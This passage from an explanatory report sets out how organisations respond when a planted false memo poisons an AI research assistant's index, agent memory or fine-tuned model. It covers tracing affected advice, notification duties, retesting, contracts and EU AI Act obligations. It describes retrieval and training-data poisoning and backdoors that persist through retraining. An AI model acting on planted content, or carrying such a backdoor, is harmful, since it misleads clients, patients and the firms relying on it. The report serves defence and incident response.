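| Agent memory | Delete the false entry and entries based on it, or clear the memory | Search for the false claim | Reworded copies |
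| The firm's fine-tuned model | Discard it and fine-tune the original model again on cleaned data | Repeat the tests that exposed the fault | Bad examples that nobody recognised |
| The provider's model | Use an earlier version or a different model | Ask what data the versions share, then test | The same backdoor, if both versions learned it |

An index is easier to clean than a model because each passage is a separate record, whereas the effect of poisoned training data is spread across the weights. Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor, so replacing the model is safer than trying to repair it.

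Returning to an earlier version of a model helps only if the developer trained that version before the poisoned data entered the training set. If the poison was in the original pre-training data, every version built on that training could have the same backdoor. A firm that rents its model also depends on the provider to keep old versions available.

### Tracing and correcting the advice

Restoring the index changes only future answers, not advice already sent to a client or an argument a judge has already read. If the hospitals accepted a low settlement in March because of the memo, restoring the index in April will not reopen the case.

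The firm first searches its log for every prompt that contained a passage from the memo. It should review all the resulting answers, including those that didn't cite the memo, because the memo may still have influenced them or pushed a genuine judgment out of the search results.

Some of those answers will have become advice notes that lawyers filed in the same index. The assistant may then have used the notes to answer other people's questions. The firm has to repeat the search for each affected note until it finds no more. With invented figures, the search might go like this:

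| Search | Bad documents | Answers whose prompts contained them |
|---|---|---|
| First | The planted memo | 40 |
| Second | Six advice notes based on those answers | 22 |
| Third | One more advice note | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 65 |

If the firm had searched only for the original memo, it would have missed 25 of the 65 answers and left seven bad documents in the index, where they could have continued to mislead people after the repair.

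For each answer, the firm has to find the client matter, what the lawyer did with the answer and who has relied on it. It should start with work that has an approaching deadline, such as a court filing or a settlement offer that the client hasn't yet accepted. Someone should then redo the research from published judgments, without using the assistant. At two hours per answer, that would take 130 hours.

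Tracing also depends on how long the firm keeps its logs. If the memo had been in the index for nine months and the logs went back only six months, the firm would have to check all its advice on liability caps from the first three months.

### Telling clients, patients and regulators

Lawyers may have to tell a client about bad advice even if no information leaked. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 481 (2018) interprets the duty to keep clients informed as requiring lawyers to tell current clients about material errors. An error is material if it is reasonably likely to harm the client, or serious enough that it would reasonably make the client consider changing lawyers. The opinion is not binding in itself, and it does not extend the duty to former clients.

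Doctors in the UK have a similar duty. The General Medical Council's *Good medical practice*, in force since January 2024, requires them to be open and honest with patients when things go wrong. If a patient has suffered harm or distress, the doctor should put matters right where possible, apologise and promptly explain what happened. A hospital that finds a poisoned entry in its image store would therefore need to trace which patients' diagnoses relied on it.

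Financial firms have the tightest deadline. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a bank must send its first notice of a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that an incident involving AI may fall under DORA. Slightly slanted answers from an AI system might not count as a major incident, no matter how many customers received them.

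Data breach rules depend on the information involved. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk to the people affected is high, it must usually tell them too. US hospitals covered by the health privacy law HIPAA must notify patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, all 50 US states also have their own breach notification laws.

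Under the GDPR, unlawfully altering personal data also counts as a breach. Falsifying a patient's allergy record may therefore trigger the 72-hour deadline even if nothing is taken. A false memo about liability caps would not be a breach if it contained no personal data, though the firm would have to check whether the intruder had also seen personal data elsewhere. The hospital group's settlement figure may not be personal data either, even though its loss could cost the hospitals millions.

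The European Commission has proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limiting these reports to high-risk breaches. The EU had not adopted these changes as of summer 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Testing before a restart

Before lawyers use the assistant again, the firm should try to reproduce the fault on an isolated copy. If the fault still affected half the answers on liability caps, ten questions would almost certainly expose it. If it affected only a tenth, the firm would need 29 questions for a 95% chance of finding it. The firm should also repeat its tests on other subjects, since a restored index or a different model may have introduced new errors.

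The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring service in stages with extra monitoring, then reviewing the response within one or two weeks. Calder & Rowe could first let a few lawyers search published judgments, then restore client files, and finally the connectors that can send information out. Before restoring anything, it has to close the route the attacker used, because someone could file the memo again if the contractor's account still works.

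### What the provider and the deployer can each see

The Coalition for Secure AI makes providers responsible for the model and the computers that run it, and deployers responsible for what goes into each prompt, for filters in their own applications and for detecting incidents. This division is reasonable for a planted memo, which the provider would see only as text in a prompt. It works badly for a theft on the provider's computers, because the deployer cannot see those computers. According to Rao and colleagues, specialists have not settled who should monitor an AI system.

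A contract can give the deployer some of the information it lacks:

| Event | What the provider can see | What the deployer can see | Contract term that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change to the model | What changed and when | Different answers | Advance notice, and time to test while the old version remains available |
| An intruder copying prompts | Activity on its own computers | Usually nothing | Notice within a fixed number of hours, with access to the relevant logs |
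| A request passing to another company | The next company on the route | Often only the first company | A current list of subcontractors, and notice before it changes |
| A security control failing | Its own test results | The provider's promises | A right to audit, or an independent auditor's report |
| A false memo entering the index | Perhaps passages in a prompt | Who filed it and which clients it affected | None, because the deployer holds the records |

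A promise to report breaches "promptly" allows long delays, so a deployer should ask for a deadline in hours. The notice should also identify the affected accounts and dates, or the deployer won't know which clients to warn.

A provider with zero data retention (ZDR) has no stored prompts to hand over. The deployer could keep the prompts and answers itself, while the provider keeps only the time, account, model version and route of each request. After an incident, the deployer could match the two records.

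Some of these terms are already compulsory. Under the GDPR, a company that processes personal data for another must obtain permission to use subcontractors, allow audits and report breaches without undue delay. DORA requires banks' contracts with technology providers to include help with incidents and, for critical services, rights to inspect and audit. A law firm or consultancy can ask for the same terms to protect confidential business information, but a large provider may refuse to change its standard contract. A small firm may have to accept an auditor's report instead, and choose its provider partly by how much detail that report gives.

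After the NSA's 2025 guidance, Alston & Bird advised firms to involve procurement staff, lawyers, data scientists and security specialists when bringing in an outside model (Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025)). After signing the contract, a firm has much less power to ask for logs.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality and inputs designed to cause errors. The article does not prescribe a detection rate or a particular test.

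Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider first, and then the authorities. If the provider's instructions don't cover poisoning, a deployer could follow them and still not look for it.

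Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse information about how the system performs throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents. These include death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The usual limit is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could hide the cause, which is another reason to copy evidence before cleaning anything.

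A deployer can also be a provider under the Act, because a provider includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name. A bank that builds a credit-scoring tool on another company's model may therefore have both sets of duties for the tool.

The Digital Omnibus, a law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Articles 15 and 26 along with most other rules for high-risk systems. Its official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets two dates, and which one applies depends on the use:

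| Professional use | High-risk? | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer's research for a client | No, according to draft guidelines | – |
| A judge's research on the facts or law of a case | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Screening job applicants | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes, except to detect fraud | 2 December 2027 |
| Pricing a person's life or health insurance | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
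| Deciding who is eligible for public healthcare | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a medical device that needs outside safety assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| General coding or consultancy research | Usually no | – |

In May 2026, the European Commission published non-binding draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that lawyers' tools fall outside the category because lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. Calder & Rowe's research assistant would probably be exempt from the high-risk rules, but a tool that the firm uses to screen job applicants would not. A high-risk system stays in the category even if a person makes the final decision.

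Small differences in purpose can determine whether an AI system used in healthcare is high-risk. In one of the European Commission's examples, a public authority's system that checks whether someone is eligible for a mammogram is high-risk. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care may not be, even though poisoned data could cause either system to miss a patient.

Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III and these two articles are in a different chapter. But the postponed parts include the rules that define a high-risk system. Until those rules apply, providers probably have few if any systems to report on under Article 73. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance on monitoring plans, three months before the first group of duties starts.

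A system already in use before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But systems intended for public authorities, which could include some public hospitals' systems, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The duties of companies that supply general-purpose models started earlier, on 2 August 2025, according to the amended *Article 113*. Providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the reports go to regulators, so a law firm that rents the model may still need a contract to get the same information.

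### Do these duties produce detection or paperwork?

A duty to report attacks does not ensure that they are detected. The 15-day limit for reporting a serious incident under Article 73 starts only when someone becomes aware of it, and the model hosts that didn't know about their own breaches could not have reported them. A company could also keep six months of logs without anyone reading them.

Vague terms in the definition of a serious incident add to the paperwork, and DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of them. For example, a planted document could make a bank's tool underestimate the creditworthiness of 200 applicants by a few points each. The bank's lawyers might then take longer to decide whether this breached anyone's fundamental rights than its engineers take to find the document.

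Supporters reply that providers disclose little without a duty to do so. Rao and colleagues found that organisations share too little information about data, model components and incidents. Microsoft, for example, reportedly said nothing about the gap in Copilot's audit log. Taylor Wessing (2025) describes incident reporting as the core of the EU's system for monitoring AI after release. Regulators can also get answers that an ordinary customer might not. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

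The reply is convincing about disclosure but less so about detection. One report can prompt other organisations to search for the same attack, and they can use logs that nobody read at the time to identify affected clients later. But somebody still has to notice the first case. Of the four articles, Article 15 comes closest to requiring that, because its security measures include detecting attacks. Its value will depend on what regulators accept as evidence. They could measure detection from the results of planted test attacks, whereas a written policy on poisoning would show them little.
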